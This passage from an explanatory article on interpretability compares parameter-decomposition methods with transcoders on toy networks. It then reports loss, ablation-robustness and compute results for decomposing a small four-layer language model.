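The stochastic method also worked on the three-layer toy network, whereas the older one worked poorly on networks with more than two layers. In the two-layer network, the recovered neuron contributions were slightly too large, and the researchers did not know why.

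The known units of these networks are not entirely certain, because the researchers knew which functions the networks computed but did not know at first whether the MLP's output weights formed one mechanism or a separate one for each function. For the one-layer network, the older method found 100 mechanisms, while the stochastic method found a single one that used all 50 neurons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the older result to a badly chosen setting.

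Both methods have an advantage over CLTs in handling skipped steps, because their components must add up to the network's own weights and so can't add a connection that the network lacks. In the XOR network, the last neuron's weights would have to appear in some component, and removing that component would change the answer on every true input. Both methods also favour mechanisms within a single layer, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges, whereas CLTs are biased towards latents that write to many layers.

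With the stochastic method, someone still has to group subcomponents from different layers into one unit. That was easy in the toy networks because the researchers knew the functions. Grouping subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs would also join the steps of a chain. For example, in the multi-step circuit from the table, the network needs layer 1's weights for v and layer 2's weights for u on exactly the same inputs.

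We can also use the weights to check the grouping. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) treats each weight component as a pair of directions, one that it reads and one that it writes. We can take the dot product of the direction a component in layer 1 writes and the direction a component in layer 2 reads. If both directions have length 1, the dot product is 0 in network A and 1 in network B.

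In the toy networks, this check would probably show that layer 2 depends to some extent on layer 1, because layer 2 can't read xᵢ without also reading what layer 1 added to it. The recovered components show which neurons in each layer serve a function, but not whether layer 2 would compute the same thing without layer 1.

### From toy networks to a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter method that also searches for the most damaging combinations of ablations during training, since random ablations may miss them. Suppose one component writes 1 along u and another writes −1, as when a layer erases an earlier feature. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method should count both as important.

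The method split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model into about 10,000 subcomponents that were ever in use. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings, and it needed 205 subcomponents per token on average. Its original prediction loss was 2.71. Weakening the unneeded subcomponents by random amounts raised the loss to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute. Removing them completely raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for "unneeded".

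Bushnaq and colleagues still found harmful combinations when they searched for them in repeated steps. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more, though they argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

They also compared the method with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. At the same sparsity, their method increased the loss less under all three definitions of sparsity they used. But they had trained their method to match the model's output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they gave all the methods matching objectives, the clear advantage disappeared, although their method still performed better when the evaluation differed from the training.

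The experiment provides little evidence about features that span layers. Bushnaq and colleagues developed an explicit way to group subcomponents but rarely used it, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. A four-layer model also has few spare layers to spread a computation across.

The computation required may limit how far the method can scale. The network that predicts causal importance has eight transformer layers with about 400 million weights, roughly six times as many parameters as the model it helps explain. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team calls the approach "more-or-less ready" to apply at scale to models that people care about. In the paper, the team is more cautious and expects the method to need further improvement for larger models.
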